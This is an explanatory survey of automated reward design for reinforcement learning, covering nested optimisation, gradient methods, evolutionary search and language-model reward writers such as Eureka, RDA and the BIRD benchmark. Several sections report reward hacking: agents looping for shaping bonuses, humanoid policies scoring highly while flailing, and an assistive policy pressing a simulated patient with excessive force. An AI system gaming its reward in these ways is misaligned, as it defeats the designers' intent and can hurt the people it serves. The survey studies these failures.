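The inner optimisation is ordinary reinforcement learning with the shaped reward. The outer optimisation scores each shaping reward only by the task metric, so one that draws the agent away from the task gets a low score however much shaped reward the agent collects.

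In the corridor, w could be the bonus for each move right. J is then 0.91 when the bonus is below about 0.0205 and 0 when it is above, because looping then yields more shaped reward than walking to the goal. At the threshold, both are optimal for the shaped reward, so J has no single value. *A Hessian-Free Actor-Critic Algorithm for Bi-Level Reinforcement Learning* (2026) states reward shaping in this nested form and handles such ties by adding a rule that selects one of the optimal policies.

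Training usually stops before the policy is optimal, so J also depends on how quickly the agent learns. *On Learning Intrinsic Rewards for Policy Gradient Methods* (Zheng, Oh and Singh, 2018) therefore defines the best added reward for a particular combination of agent and environment. An agent with little memory or training time may do better with a reward that changes the optimal policy, if it could never have learned the original one anyway. But the same reward may work badly with another algorithm, as Booth and colleagues found with hand-written rewards.

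Nobody has a formula for J(θ*(w)). To find its value for one w, the program has to train a policy and test it, which can take millions of steps. In *Automated Reinforcement Learning*, Refaei Afshar, Vanschoren and colleagues (2022) give this heavy computation as one reason why methods that automate other kinds of machine learning do not transfer directly to reinforcement learning.

### Trying candidates from outside

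Satinder Singh, Richard Lewis and Andrew Barto formulated the nested problem as the optimal reward framework in 2009. According to Zheng and colleagues, the early work searched exhaustively through a set of reward functions, which becomes impractical as the set grows. Five weights with ten possible values each make 100,000 candidates, and each candidate needs its own training run.

Evolutionary search avoids trying every combination by training a population of candidates, keeping the better ones and varying them to produce the next generation. Niekum, Barto and Spector applied genetic programming to reward functions in 2010. In genetic programming, the candidates are small programs, which the search changes at random or recombines (Bai, Cheng and Jin, *Evolutionary Reinforcement Learning*, 2023). The search can therefore alter the form of a reward as well as its weights. Eureka and its successors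 instead have a language model write the candidate programs.

In *Evolving Rewards to Automate Reinforcement Learning*, Faust, Francis and Mehta (2019) tested a search over reward weights on four simulated bodies. Their rewards had up to four terms: achievement (speed or height), effort, impact and survival. The search worked like the one for navigation, with 100 workers and up to 1,000 agents. It chose the next weights using a statistical model, fitted to all the scores so far, that predicted how well untried weights would do and how uncertain each prediction was.

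The baseline used the same optimisation program and training budget to tune learning settings, such as the learning rate and discount factor, instead of the reward. Tuning the reward gave better results on all four bodies with soft actor-critic (SAC), an algorithm that reuses stored experience, but on only two, a walker and a humanoid, with PPO.

The largest gain was 489%, for distance travelled by the humanoid with SAC. The best agent from the reward search went about 5.9 times as far as the best agent from tuning the learning settings. This comparison is fairer than one with a single hand-tuned agent, since the best of 1,000 attempts will usually beat one attempt. But the percentage depends on how far the baseline got, and the gains on the simpler bodies were relatively small. Faust and colleagues left the learning settings at their defaults during the reward search, so the result doesn't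 show how much tuning both together would have added.

The chosen weights differed greatly between algorithms. When the task was to stand up and the metric was height, the survival term got a weight of 0.97 with SAC and 0.02 with PPO. This could mean that each algorithm needs its own reward, or that the weight of this term hardly matters.

### A gradient through one policy update

Searching from outside the agent's learning process gives only a score for each candidate reward. A gradient also shows how to change each of the reward's parameters, which makes it possible to learn rewards with thousands of them. Jonathan Sorg, Singh and Lewis computed such gradients in 2010 for agents that choose actions by planning with a model of the environment. Zheng and colleagues note that this method changed only the reward, because the planner was fixed. They extended the idea to agents that also learn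 their policy.

Their derivation starts from one policy update:

θ′ = θ + α Σ gᵢGᵢ(w)

Here gᵢ is the direction in which θ must move to make the i-th action more likely, and Gᵢ(w) is the return that followed this action, including the shaping reward. Since w affects the true score only through the updated policy, the chain rule gives

dJ/dw = (dJ/dθ′) × (dθ′/dw)

dθ′/dw = α Σ gᵢ × dGᵢ/dw

The first factor is an ordinary policy gradient, computed with the true reward alone. The second measures how a small change in w would have changed the update. If w is the weight of a single shaping term, dGᵢ/dw is the discounted sum of that term from step i onwards.

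Suppose an agent chooses once between going right, for a true reward of 1, and going left, for a true reward of 0. The designer mistakenly adds a bonus w = 0.5 for going left. The policy goes right with probability 1/(1 + e^−θ) and starts at θ = 0, where that probability is 50%. After one average update with α = 1, it rises to 53.1%. It would have risen to 56.2% with no bonus, and to 62.2% with a penalty of 1 for going left. The derivative of the true score with respect to w is about −0.06, so the outer update lowers w. Repeated updates would shrink the harmful bonus to zero and then turn it into a useful penalty.

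On 15 Atari games, Zheng and colleagues compared an A2C agent that learned an added reward in this way with one that used only the game score. The agent with the learned reward did better on every game, and by more than 10% on nine. However, they reported its best results from a search over six values of one setting and four of another, while the score-only agent kept its default settings. Their tests on five robot tasks are better evidence because they did not tune the method for each task. In those tests, the agent received its true reward only once every 20 steps, and the learned reward improved performance on four tasks and worsened it on one.

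The outer gradient requires some variation in the true reward. If every attempt fails, dJ/dθ′ is zero and provides no basis for choosing one shaping reward over another. A 20-step delay in the reward is a much milder problem than a goal the agent has never reached.

### What the shortcut leaves out

The derivation above treats θ as independent of w, although earlier updates to θ also used w. The resulting gradient is truncated, meaning it accounts for the effect of w on the next policy but not on the policy at the end of training. It can therefore miss the benefit of an exploration bonus that makes the next policy worse but helps the agent find the goal a thousand updates later.

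Hu, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Utilize Shaping Rewards*, derive the version that keeps the earlier dependence:

dθ′/dw = (I + α Σ GᵢHᵢ) × dθ/dw + α Σ gᵢ × dGᵢ/dw

I is the identity matrix, and Hᵢ contains the second derivatives of the log-probability of the i-th action with respect to every pair of policy parameters. For a policy with 10,000 parameters, each Hᵢ has 100 million entries. For a batch of N actions, n policy parameters and m reward parameters, the researchers estimate that the truncated gradient needs computation proportional to N(n + m), and the full gradient up to Nn³. They suggest using a small policy, approximating the second derivatives or leaving them out.

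A program can also store the whole sequence of updates and work backwards through it, but memory use then grows with the length of training. For a policy of a million parameters at four bytes each, storing the parameters alone takes 4 megabytes per update, or 4 gigabytes for a thousand updates.

Gupta, Chandak and colleagues (2023), in *Behavior Alignment via Reward Function Optimization*, avoid storing the sequence by looking only at where training ends. Let U(θ, w) be the average policy update. At the end of training it is zero, and it must remain zero if w changes slightly and the agent trains to the end again. Differentiating this condition gives

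dθ*/dw = −H⁻¹A

where H is the derivative of U with respect to θ, and A its derivative with respect to w. This expression doesn't depend on the path of training, but H again contains second derivatives, and the program needs its inverse.

The inverse can be written as a sum, η[I + (I − ηH) + (I − ηH)² + …], if η is small enough and H has the right sign. Automatic differentiation can multiply each term by a vector without constructing H, so memory grows only linearly with the number of parameters. Gupta and colleagues stopped the sum after the fifth power, which is another truncation. With η set to suit the largest curvature, these six terms recover only about 6% of the inverse in a direction where the curvature is a hundredth of the largest.

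Training to the end can also make the derivative of J zero. In the left-or-right example, every bonus w below 1 eventually gives the same policy, always going right, so the derivative stays zero until w reaches 1, where the score drops abruptly. The researchers therefore add a penalty on large policy parameters during training. With a penalty of 0.05θ² in the example, the trained policy goes right 82% of the time at w = 0 and 73% at w = 0.5, so the derivative is no longer zero.

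After each change of reward, their program updates the previous policy 15 times with stored episodes instead of training to the end. The whole procedure therefore takes about as long as one training run, but the condition U = 0 holds only approximately.

### Learning how far to trust a given shaping reward

Instead of building a reward from nothing, Hu, Wang and colleagues take a shaping term f that someone has already written and learn a weight for it in each situation:

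R′ = R + z(s, a) × f(s, a)

A negative weight z reverses the effect of a shaping term. In one cart-pole test, the given term penalised the agent for bringing the pole closer to upright. Agents that simply added this term kept the pole up only briefly. With continuous actions, the two versions that differentiate through policy updates learned negative weights and kept the pole up for about 180 of 200 steps, close to what the same learner achieved without the harmful term.

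The version with a single weight for all situations learned faster than the more flexible versions when the shaping term was entirely helpful or entirely harmful. The flexible versions did better only when the term was helpful when the pole leaned one way and harmful when it leaned the other. A designer who suspects only that a bonus is too large may therefore need just one adjustable weight.

*Learning to Shape Rewards using a Game of Two Partners* (2021) objects that this approach requires a useful shaping reward to begin with. The test with the harmful term suggests a weaker requirement, since a consistently misleading shaping reward becomes useful once reversed. But no weight can produce guidance in states where f is zero. The paper's method, ROSA, uses a second learning agent to build the shaping reward from scratch and decide in which states to add it.

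Gupta and colleagues learn a combination of the true reward, the designer's auxiliary reward and a new term. The outer optimisation also sets the discount factor, with a small penalty for high values. This favours rewards that work even for a short-sighted learner, much like Sowerby and colleagues' search for a low subjective discount. The table shows average cart-pole scores, where 500 was the best result. The auxiliary reward favoured the actions of either a good controller or a bad one.

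| Use of the auxiliary reward | Good advice | Bad advice |
|---|---|---|
| Simply added | 499 | 9 |
| Used as a potential | 9 | 500 |
| Learned combination | 487 | 476 |

The agent in the middle row used potentials that depend on the action but lacked the correction such potentials need, so its result does not show a failure of potential-based shaping itself. Subtracting a potential of 5 from the recommended action and −1 from the others puts the recommended action at a disadvantage of 6, so good advice has the effect of bad advice and vice versa.

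The researchers also prove that potential-based shaping, even with a correct potential, doesn't change the average update in policy-gradient methods that use complete returns. The shaping rewards after any state add up to the same total whichever action the agent takes, so shaping can only make the updates more or less noisy. This is one reason to learn rewards outside the potential-based family, although those rewards lack its guarantee.

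### Adding up the cost

For a search from outside, the amount of experience is

total steps = candidates × steps per training run × repeated runs per candidate

and the time until the search finishes is

waiting time = (candidates ÷ parallel workers) × time for one run

With 1,000 candidates and 100 workers, the search takes as long as ten training runs. Adding workers shortens the search but doesn't reduce the total computation. It also leaves the search with fewer results to guide its choices, because it has to choose more of its candidates before earlier ones have finished training.

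The table lists published budgets for a single task. The gradient methods were run repeatedly to measure how reliably they work, so someone who only wanted a policy could use a single run.

| Method and task | Runs | Steps per run | Total steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faust and colleagues, SAC, any body | up to 1,000 candidates | 2 million | 2 billion |
| Faust and colleagues, PPO, ant or walker | up to 1,000 candidates | 19.8 million | 19.8 billion |
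| Faust and colleagues, PPO, humanoid tasks | up to 1,000 candidates | 158.4 million | 158.4 billion |
| Zheng and colleagues, one Atari game | 5 repeats | 50 million | 250 million |
| Zheng and colleagues, one robot task | 10 repeats | 1 million | 10 million |
| Hu, Wang and colleagues, cart-pole | 20 repeats | 1.2 million | 24 million |
| Hu, Wang and colleagues, one robot task | 10 repeats | 3.2 or 4.8 million | 32 or 48 million |

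The amount of computation a search needs depends as much on the steps per run as on the number of candidates. For the humanoid, switching from PPO to SAC cut the experience needed for a search by a factor of 79. Computation probably fell by less, since algorithms differ in how much work they do per step.

The totals also leave out the search for the methods' own settings. If Zheng and colleagues tried all 24 combinations of their two settings with five runs each, each Atari game took 6 billion steps, more than an outside search with SAC. Gupta and colleagues report the computing for their whole study, which comes to about 15 to 16 years on a single processor thread, or about six days on a thousand threads.

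Repeating training runs is the easiest part of a search to skip and the riskiest to leave out. Suppose one reward is better than another by 5 points on average, and scores vary between runs with a standard deviation of 10. The worse reward scores higher about 36% of the time after one run each, and about 21% of the time after five runs each. A search can limit the extra computation by repeating runs only for its finalists. Retraining the best ten of 1,000 candidates five times each adds 50 runs, or 5%.

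### Cheaper routes

An evolutionary search that starts every generation from untrained policies discards what earlier agents have learned. Bai and colleagues contrast this with population-based training, in which a poorly performing agent copies both the policy and the settings of a better one, then changes the settings slightly and continues training. The search takes about as long as one training run if there are enough workers for the population. A 2019 project used this method to learn reward values for events in the video game Quake III, and its agents reached human level in capture-the-flag mode.

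Another option is to train several candidates for a short time and give more training to the promising ones. Training 16 candidates for a tenth of a run each and then finishing the best two takes the equivalent of 3.4 full runs instead of 16. ORSO, a method from 2024, keeps a separate policy for each shaping reward and repeatedly chooses which one to train next, so a candidate that fell behind early can still get more training.

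Both approaches may discard rewards that make agents learn slowly but perform well in the end, such as the step penalty in Vasan and colleagues' experiments. In Faust and colleagues' reward search, some agents also reached their best performance only late in training.

Tsao, Wagenmaker and Levine (2026), in *Learning Process Rewards via Success Visitation Matching for Efficient RL*, train a classifier instead of using a set of candidates. The classifier learns to distinguish the states and actions of successful episodes from those of failed ones. Its output provides an estimate of the ratio between how often a state and action occur in successes and how often they occur in failures. The shaping reward is the logarithm of this ratio, kept within a fixed limit. For example, a way of gripping a cup that occurs at a given step in 20% of successes and 5% of failures has a ratio of 4 and a reward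 of about 1.4, before weighting. The classifier continues to train as new episodes arrive.

The researchers prove that, if actions always have the same outcomes, any policy optimal for the combined reward is also optimal for the original success reward. This holds because an action that once led to success from a given state can do so again. The argument is weaker when outcomes depend on chance. If a gamble works one time in ten and the only attempt so far happened to succeed, the gamble gets the maximum bonus until later failures lower it.

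With this reward, fine-tuning of π₀, a model that controls robots from images and instructions, converged about twice as fast as with the success reward alone. The agent also learned some real-robot tasks that it had failed to learn with the success reward alone. The method requires one extra classifier and no outer search. But the classifier needs examples of success to learn from, and Tsao and colleagues focused on improving policies that had already learned from other data. The method is less promising for an untrained agent on a task where it never succeeds by chance.

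### The metric still has to be right

All these methods rely on a given measure of success, whether a distance, a game score or a label at the end of each episode. They can correct a bad shaping reward because agents trained with it do poorly on that measure, but they can't detect errors in the measure itself. If OpenAI had used the CoastRunners score to choose among shaping rewards for its racing boat, the search would have favoured those that led the boat to the lagoon sooner.

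A mild version of this happened when Faust and colleagues taught the humanoid to stand up. They ran the reward search once with the task's standard return as the metric and once with the height reached. The search with SAC and the standard return produced the only policy that stood up fully, but that policy then repeatedly fell over and stood up again. The policy found using height rose steadily to just above a kneeling position and stayed there. Neither metric captured the whole aim, which was to stand up and remain standing.

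The researchers scored agents on the humanoid's height rather than on whether it reached about 1.4 metres, its approximate standing height, because few agents ever got that high. Many stopped at about 0.4, 0.6 or 0.75 metres, perhaps sitting up or kneeling on one knee, and a success-or-failure metric would have given them all the same score. The outer search would then have had the same difficulty as an agent with a sparse reward. Measuring height gave the search something to improve on, but the designers had to guess what partial success looks like, as they would when writing a shaping reward by hand.

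## Language models that write reward functions

Most of the searches above adjusted the weights of terms that a person had chosen. A language model can write the whole reward function as computer code, so a search can start from a description of the task in ordinary English. The usual method is the same nested search as before, with a language model proposing the candidates. The model receives the description and some account of the simulator, often its source code, and writes several candidate reward functions. A program checks that each one runs, trains a policy on it and scores the policy. The model then receives the best candidate, with information about how training went, and writes a new set, and the cycle repeats.

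### Eureka's 400 training runs per task

*Eureka* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2023) is an early version of this loop built around GPT-4. In each round, GPT-4 wrote 16 candidate reward functions, and the program trained one policy on each. The feedback listed the task metric and the value of every reward term at intervals during training. The prompt suggested rescaling, rewriting or dropping any term that hardly changed, because the agent had failed to optimise it. Leaving the individual terms out of the feedback lowered the average score on nine tasks by 28.6%.

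One search had five rounds, totaling 80 training runs, and took less than a day on a machine with eight A100 graphics processors. The researchers ran five searches per task and kept the best reward, so each result required 400 training runs.

"Eureka: Human-Level Reward Design via Coding Large Language Models" reports that Eureka's rewards outperformed human-written ones on 83% of 29 simulated robot tasks, or 24 tasks. This figure probably includes ties, because the paper elsewhere gives 24 as the number of tasks on which Eureka matched or beat the human reward. The average improvement was 52%, on a scale where training on the bare task metric scores 0 and training on the human-written reward scores 1.

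The benchmarks' developers had tuned the learner's settings for the human-written rewards, which gave those rewards an advantage. But Eureka's reward was the best of 400 candidates on the same metric used for the comparison, while each human-written reward was a single function. On several tasks, the researchers also started Eureka's search from the human-written reward, and the resulting rewards outperformed both the original and those from the ordinary search. They suggest that people usually know which quantities matter but are less good at turning them into a reward.

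*Text2Reward* (Xie, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) relied more on people. An expert first described the simulator to the model as a compact set of Python classes. The generated rewards did about as well as expert-written ones, or better, on 13 of 17 manipulation tasks. After training, someone could watch a video of the policy and type a correction. For example, the instruction to make a four-legged robot lie down left unclear which way up it should be, and one sentence of feedback resolved the ambiguity.

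### A vision model as the judge

Eureka's feedback consists of numbers, which may look the same whether a robot pushes a package to its destination or throws it there. In *Reward Design Agent for Reinforcement Learning*, Lee, Subramanian and colleagues (2026) add a model that can interpret images. Their method, RDA, splits the instruction into subtasks and shows the model frames from each trained policy's episodes. The model scores each subtask 0, 0.5 or 1 and explains the score. RDA uses the average score to choose which candidate to keep and the explanations to guide the revision.

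In one run, a simulated humanoid had to walk up to a package and push it to a target, but it leaned on the package with its torso instead of using its hands. The vision model scored the hand-contact subtask 0.5. The revised code multiplied the reward for moving the package by a measure of contact with both hands, so pushing with the torso alone no longer earned that reward. The policy reached 100% success early in the search, when its instruction-following score was only 0.30. By the end of the search, that score had risen to 0.68.

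On four humanoid tasks, the average score for following instructions was 0.70 for RDA, 0.47 for Eureka and 0.25 for the human-written rewards. RDA's success rate was 42%, slightly below Eureka's, and the human-written rewards' was 8%. On 12 tabletop tasks, the two automated methods had success rates of 90% and 87%.

However, another vision model, GPT-4.1, produced the scores for following instructions. RDA used GPT-5 to choose its rewards, and the two models may share preferences or blind spots that people don't have. The improvement in these scores is therefore weaker evidence than an improvement in human ratings would be.

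### Six methods with the same training budget

*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026), by researchers at the University of Edinburgh and Anthropic, gives the most direct comparison of such methods. Its benchmark, BIRD, represents each method as a list of settings for one shared program, so methods with the same setting run the same code for it. In the main comparison, Claude Opus 5 wrote all the rewards, and every method used the same learning algorithm on a given task. Each search had five rounds of eight candidates, with one exception.

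| Method | Candidates per round | What it revises |
|---|---|---|
| Eureka | 8 | The candidate with the best score |
| R* | 8 | The same, but it also swaps terms between earlier rewards |
| RF-Agent | 8 | Any promising candidate in a search tree |
| REvolve | 8 | Members of several separate populations |
| RDA | 8 | The candidate that the vision model rates highest |
| CARD | 1 | Its only candidate |

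Candidate rewards can differ widely within a single round. In one round, a simulated robot arm had to press a button. Using Eureka's settings, the language model wrote eight rewards, all of which passed the checks on their code. Eureka trained a policy on each for a million steps. The best policy pressed the button in 89% of test episodes and the worst in none. Eureka kept the best reward and gave the model a record of how its terms for reaching, pressing and centring had changed during training, and the model revised the reward. The round used 8 million steps, 7 million of them on rewards that Eureka then dropped.

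The comparison covered 21 tasks from four collections: Meta-World (a robot arm handling objects), MuJoCo (mostly simple simulated bodies), Assistax (a robot helping a patient) and HumanoidBench (a walking or crawling humanoid). REvolve did best on average in every collection except HumanoidBench, where RDA was ahead. No other method consistently beat another by more than the uncertainty in the results.

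In REvolve's original form, people compare videos of the trained policies, but BIRD ran a version that uses numerical scores instead, so the result doesn't show the value of human feedback. REvolve differed from the other methods in the comparison by maintaining several lines of candidates.

Later rounds brought smaller gains, perhaps because the model mostly adjusted the weights of existing terms. *MLREF* (2026) proposes more structured revision, in which the model adds, deletes, modifies or rewrites one module of the reward at a time. *BIRD* also measured how far four methods' rewards were from the reward supplied with each task, using a distance that ignores potential-based shaping. On Meta-World this distance rose slightly over five rounds, and being closer to the supplied reward did not predict a better score. The searches were evidently finding rewards that worked but differed from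 the supplied one.

### Four helpful choices out of 30

The researchers then switched on 30 design choices one at a time, using Eureka, RDA and CARD as starting points. They tested each on nine tasks with five runs per combination. Only four clearly helped:

- judging each policy at the point in training where it earned the most of its own reward, instead of at the end
- giving the language model a summary of the feedback
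- scoring candidates by task success
- keeping the last four turns of the exchange in the prompt

If none of the 30 choices had any effect, about one would still have looked helpful by chance under 95% confidence intervals. So at least some of the four effects are probably real, though any one of them might not be. The other 26 choices had small or uncertain effects, but this doesn't prove that they do nothing.

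Those 26 include feedback on individual reward terms, which Ma and colleagues had found valuable. Such detail may help Claude Opus 5 less than it helped GPT-4, or the difference may be due to the tasks. The simulator's source code and tips on reward design also had no clear benefit.

The researchers ran 24 experiments to modify RDA on four Meta-World tasks. The resulting method combines a few simple changes, and two versions of it ranked first and second across all 21 tasks. The rankings were the same when the researchers excluded the tasks used for development.

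It is less clear how much of the improvement comes from the feedback and how much from trying more rewards. With 16 candidate rewards, results on seven of the ten Meta-World tasks were similar whether the model wrote all the candidates at once or revised them over several rounds. On three of the harder tasks, writing them all at once gave the worst results.

Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When LLM Reward Design Fails*, tested feedback on a much smaller scale, with at most three revisions per search. In one of their grid puzzles, the agent must fetch a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. The agent succeeded in 2% of episodes without shaping, 58% with a reward the model wrote in one attempt, 98% after revisions and 100% with a human-written reward. But the revision prompts also listed common mistakes, which the first prompt did not.

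When the researchers put full instructions and the list into the first prompt, much of the advantage disappeared. Across three language models and two puzzles, revision changed the success rate by between −6 and +16 percentage points, and none of the six differences was statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. A warning beforehand may provide much of the benefit of feedback afterwards, without requiring training runs.

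### What one search costs

For each of the five methods that write eight candidates per round, a BIRD search trains 40 policies. The table gives the length of the search in environment steps and its average computing time, calculated from the totals in the study's compute appendix. The averages for Meta-World and MuJoCo include CARD's searches, which use much less computing time, so a 40-policy search there takes somewhat longer than the average.

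| Tasks | Training runs | Steps per run | Steps per search | Average computing per search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta-World | 40 | 1 million | 40 million | 5.3 hours on 8 processor cores |
| MuJoCo | 40 | 1 million | 40 million | 3.5 hours on 8 processor cores |
| Assistax | 40 | 20 million | 800 million | 7.5 hours on one H200 graphics processor |
| HumanoidBench | 40 | 1 million | 40 million | 24 hours on one H200 graphics processor |

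Each search also used about 130 calls to language models and about 1.5 million tokens (pieces of text a few characters long). The whole comparison, including the two new methods, took roughly 1,500 searches and 55,000 training runs. These totals exclude the 24 development experiments and other pilot work.

These searches are smaller than the published originals. Eureka used ten times as many training runs per task. In RDA's own experiments, each tabletop search used 20 runs of 50 million steps, a billion steps in total, and each humanoid search used 40 runs of 10 million steps.

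Most such searches are practical only in simulation. A real robot that takes 20 actions per second would need about 14 hours for a million steps and 23 days for 40 such runs, not counting resets or repairs.

### Rejecting bad rewards before training

Since training is the main expense, rejecting bad candidates before training could reduce the cost. The simplest check is for faulty code. About 10% of the code in *Text2Reward* failed at first, and Xie and colleagues reduced this to nearly zero by returning the error messages to the model. But code that runs can still contain a poor reward, as the button-press round shows.

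CARD also tests each new reward function before training with it. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *A Large Language Model-Driven Reward Design Framework via Dynamic Feedback*, store successful and failed episodes from earlier training. The new function must give the successes a higher average reward per step than the failures, at least in most cases. If it doesn't, the program skips training and asks the model to revise it. They compare averages because an episode usually ends once the task succeeds, so a long failure could collect more total reward than a short success.

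However, training maximises the total reward, so this test can pass a reward function that it should reject. Wang and colleagues describe a generated reward for the key-and-door puzzle that gave 0.02 for every forward step. The agent learned to walk in circles and solved the puzzle only about 5% of the time. The table compares two possible episodes under such a reward, assuming that success adds 1.

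| Episode | Forward steps | Total reward | Average per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solves the puzzle in 50 steps | 40 | 1.8 | 0.036 |
| Circles for 600 steps | 500 | 10 | 0.017 |

CARD's test ranks the first episode higher, but the agent does better with the second. This remains true with a discount factor of 0.99. Stored episodes also may not contain the loophole that the next agent will find.

During development, the BIRD researchers tried a different screen, which checked that a reward function scored an expert demonstration higher than random behaviour. It rejected none of about 600 candidates, so it saved no training runs. Claude Opus 5 rarely, if ever, wrote a reward function bad enough to fail such an easy test. The screen also required demonstrations, and the researchers removed it.

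In BIRD, CARD used about a tenth of the other methods' steps, mainly because it writes one candidate per round and trains only four policies. It performed worse, though by less than the difference in training might suggest. Lee and colleagues found a similar trade-off in RDA. On two test tasks, raising the number of candidates per round from one to eight increased average success from 20% to 100%. So far, the clearest way to reduce computation has been to train fewer candidates and accept a worse result. A useful screen would have to predict which plausible rewards will train policies well, and the tests described here don't do that.

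### High scores for hopping and rocking

An effective search will also exploit errors in the measure that guides it. In the BIRD study, two authors looked for such errors by watching 257 clips of trained policies. They rated whether each policy completed its task and whether it did so in the way they expected, which they called naturalness. They didn't know which method had produced each clip, but they knew the purpose of the study.

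On HumanoidBench, the task was to walk or crawl, and the benchmark's own reward served as the reference. Nine of 67 trained policies earned more than 75% of this reference reward, but the raters judged all nine unnatural. Some flailed their limbs. A high reward therefore didn't guarantee recognisable walking or crawling. The result doesn't show that a higher reward made the movement worse, because nearly all the humanoid's other clips also got the lowest naturalness score.

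The researchers also wrote two simple control programs by hand, one that hopped facing backwards and one that rocked in place. Both earned about as much reference reward as the successful trained policies, so the fault lies at least partly in the benchmark's human-written reward.

One Assistax policy for scratching a simulated patient's itch scored well on the reference reward, yet at one point it pressed on the patient's arm with more than 3 kilonewtons, roughly the weight of 300 kilograms and enough to cause severe pain. The reference reward includes terms for contact force, but they were evidently too weak to rule this out. The policy scored poorly on a separate reward based on human preferences.

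A video may not reveal such a force. The human raters' judgements of completion correlated strongly with the benchmark score on Meta-World (rank correlation 0.78), but weakly on Assistax (0.36) and HumanoidBench (0.26). On policies with high benchmark scores, the vision model's ratings differed from the score by an average of 0.42 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with about 0.23 for the human raters. A search guided by such ratings may not reliably distinguish good policies from very good ones.

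The naturalness ratings came from only two people, both of whom helped design the study, so they are limited evidence of what people in general would call natural. The raters also agreed less on naturalness (0.54) than on completion (0.83). The hopping and rocking programs are stronger evidence, because anyone can run them and see what behavior the reward encourages.

### The expertise that remains

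The search automates inventing reward terms, choosing their weights and retuning them after each run. Booth and colleagues found that trained people make basic mistakes in this work even with only four numbers to choose, so automating it saves people real work. The BIRD study counts training runs and tokens but not hours of human work, so it doesn't show how much work is saved.

Someone still has to supply a simulator that exposes the right quantities, a learning algorithm that works in it, and a description of the task. Lee and colleagues had to write the instructions for HumanoidBench because the benchmark had none. When Wang and colleagues gave a language model a brief prompt, it sometimes mixed up the numbers that stand for actions or used information that didn't exist. Complete documentation eliminated these errors in the rewards they tested, but a person who knew the simulator had to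 write that documentation.

Most of the methods also need a metric, and a program can apply even a sound metric incorrectly. Wang and colleagues' program warned the model of reward hacking whenever reward was high and success was low. Two of their tasks, one running and one hopping, had no definition of success, so the program recorded a success rate of zero and issued the warning in every round. The model responded by removing useful terms from the reward. On the hopping task, the agent trained with the revised rewards scored 525, while an agent trained on the standard reward for the same total number of episodes scored 882. The researchers had to investigate the program to find the cause.

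Some of the remaining work needs no knowledge of reinforcement learning, since a layperson can see that a robot is about to fall over. Ma and colleagues taught a simulated humanoid to run by typing everyday comments on its gait after each round. This humanoid ran a little slower than the one from the automatic search, but a large majority of the 20 students who compared videos preferred it.

Other errors, such as excessive force that the video doesn't show, take more knowledge to notice. In the BIRD study, the vision model scored clips in which the camera angle hid the task's outcome. The researchers discovered this by inspection and rendered the clips again. They also found inaccurate task descriptions, which more searching would not have corrected.
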